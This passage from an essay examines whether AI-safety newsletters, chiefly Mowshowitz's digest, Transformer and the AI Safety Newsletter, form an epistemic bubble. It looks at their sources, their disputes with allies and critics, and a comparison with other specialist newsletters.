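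High overlap in sources wouldn't prove the critics right, since any careful writer covering METR's report should link to it. A general technology newsletter from the same week would be a useful comparison. If two safety-minded digests share many more sources with each other than either shares with that newsletter, they probably draw on a distinct pool of sources. Even then, links show only what the writers cite. An editor can read critics without linking to them, or link to a critic's work only to mock it.

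### How deep the disagreements go

Mowshowitz and Transformer's editors often quote opponents, Mowshowitz at length. Transformer promises "vibrant debate" and says it may publish opinion articles by company representatives, with their affiliation disclosed. But that promise begins "Beyond those core views", so the variety is among views that accept the premise that AI might transform society and endanger it.

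The digest writers also criticize prominent people on their own side. In *AI #156 Part 2*, Mowshowitz put new work by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to establish the study of existential risk, under the heading "A Very Bad Paper". In early November, his "big debate of the week" was his own attack on an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes Mowshowitz's favorite Substack.

In December, Mowshowitz criticized another of the four newsletters' publishers, the Center for AI Safety. It had released a paper proposing the "neutralization" of AI systems, which would mean removing traits that might give them a claim to rights. In *AI #197*, he wrote that the angry reactions were "extremely deserved". He argued that removing these traits would make AI systems less capable and less well aligned, and would set them against people. He thought this would be a mistake even for someone who didn't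 find it abhorrent. He wrote that people who don't want AI systems that deserve rights should consider not building them, or look for different designs.

He gave subscribers this verdict a week before the full argument, which he had put off to the next issue. His first link on the subject was to someone else's post on X, and his second was to the center's own announcement. Still, he was quick to condemn an organization that shares many of his readers and concerns, which would be odd in a group whose members protect one another.

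But none of these disputes has to reach the question that divides the whole group from its critics. The table gives four examples.

| Who disagrees | Point at issue | What both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz and the Center for AI Safety | Whether to remove traits that might ground AI rights | AI systems may become dangerously capable |
| Transformer's editors and people who have given up on policy | Whether laws can still come in time | Catastrophe is a real possibility |
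| The two camps of safety advocates in *AISN #85* | Whether to stop companies or keep the most responsible ones ahead | Careless development could be disastrous |
| Mowshowitz and forecasters who brought their dates forward | How much METR's report should change a forecast | Superintelligence may come soon enough to plan for |

Hashim and colleagues opened their case for new laws by noting that fears of an AI catastrophe were higher than ever. They called giving up on policy "defeatist" and premature, but in that opening they did not ask whether the fears were justified.

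Disagreement about the premise comes mainly from people outside the four newsletters. Hanson disputes Mowshowitz's views on AI's pace of progress and economic value, and Thompson plays down AI's dangers. Transformer has published criticism of METR's best-known benchmark, and that criticism affects some of the evidence for the premise. The AI Safety Newsletter includes less disagreement. None of its twelve titles and subtitles from June to November mentions a skeptic's argument, although one reports that economists and mathematicians expect AI to have effects soon.

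The AI Safety Newsletter is therefore closer to an epistemic bubble than Mowshowitz's newsletter is, because he reads and quotes people who reject his premise. His readers face more risk of an echo chamber, because he often tells them how far to trust those people. Readers can guard against this by reading the original argument before his reply.

### Specialist newsletters in general

Most specialist newsletters take some premise for granted. In his interview with Hashim, Filan mentioned a weekly newsletter for pig farmers, written from the point of view of people keen on pork farming. Nobody expects it to revisit the case for vegetarianism every week. According to Mowshowitz, Thompson covers AI in his business newsletter from the standpoint of profit and thinks that standpoint should prevail. Someone who reads only Thompson will hear little about catastrophe, just as readers of the AI Safety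 Newsletter hear little about why it might not happen.

The general press can be narrow in the same way. Hashim thought many journalists treated AI researchers' ideas as "kooky", interesting enough for a profile but not for ordinary news. Filan doubted that The New York Times had recently asked which candidate in the 2024 presidential election would be better at preventing an AI catastrophe. An opinion column on the question appeared a few days after the recording. Safety-minded digests exist partly to fill this gap, so they can show newspaper readers stories they would otherwise miss.

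The comparison with pig farming fails when readers use a newsletter to decide whether its premise is true. A farmer already knows there is a market for pigs, but a congressional aide who subscribes to Transformer may still be trying to work out whether transformative AI is close. The aide may also help write laws for people who have never heard of the newsletter. Such an aide needs at least one regular source whose writers doubt the premise, and will learn most from it in weeks when both sources cover the same report, as Salvaggio and the digests did with METR's.
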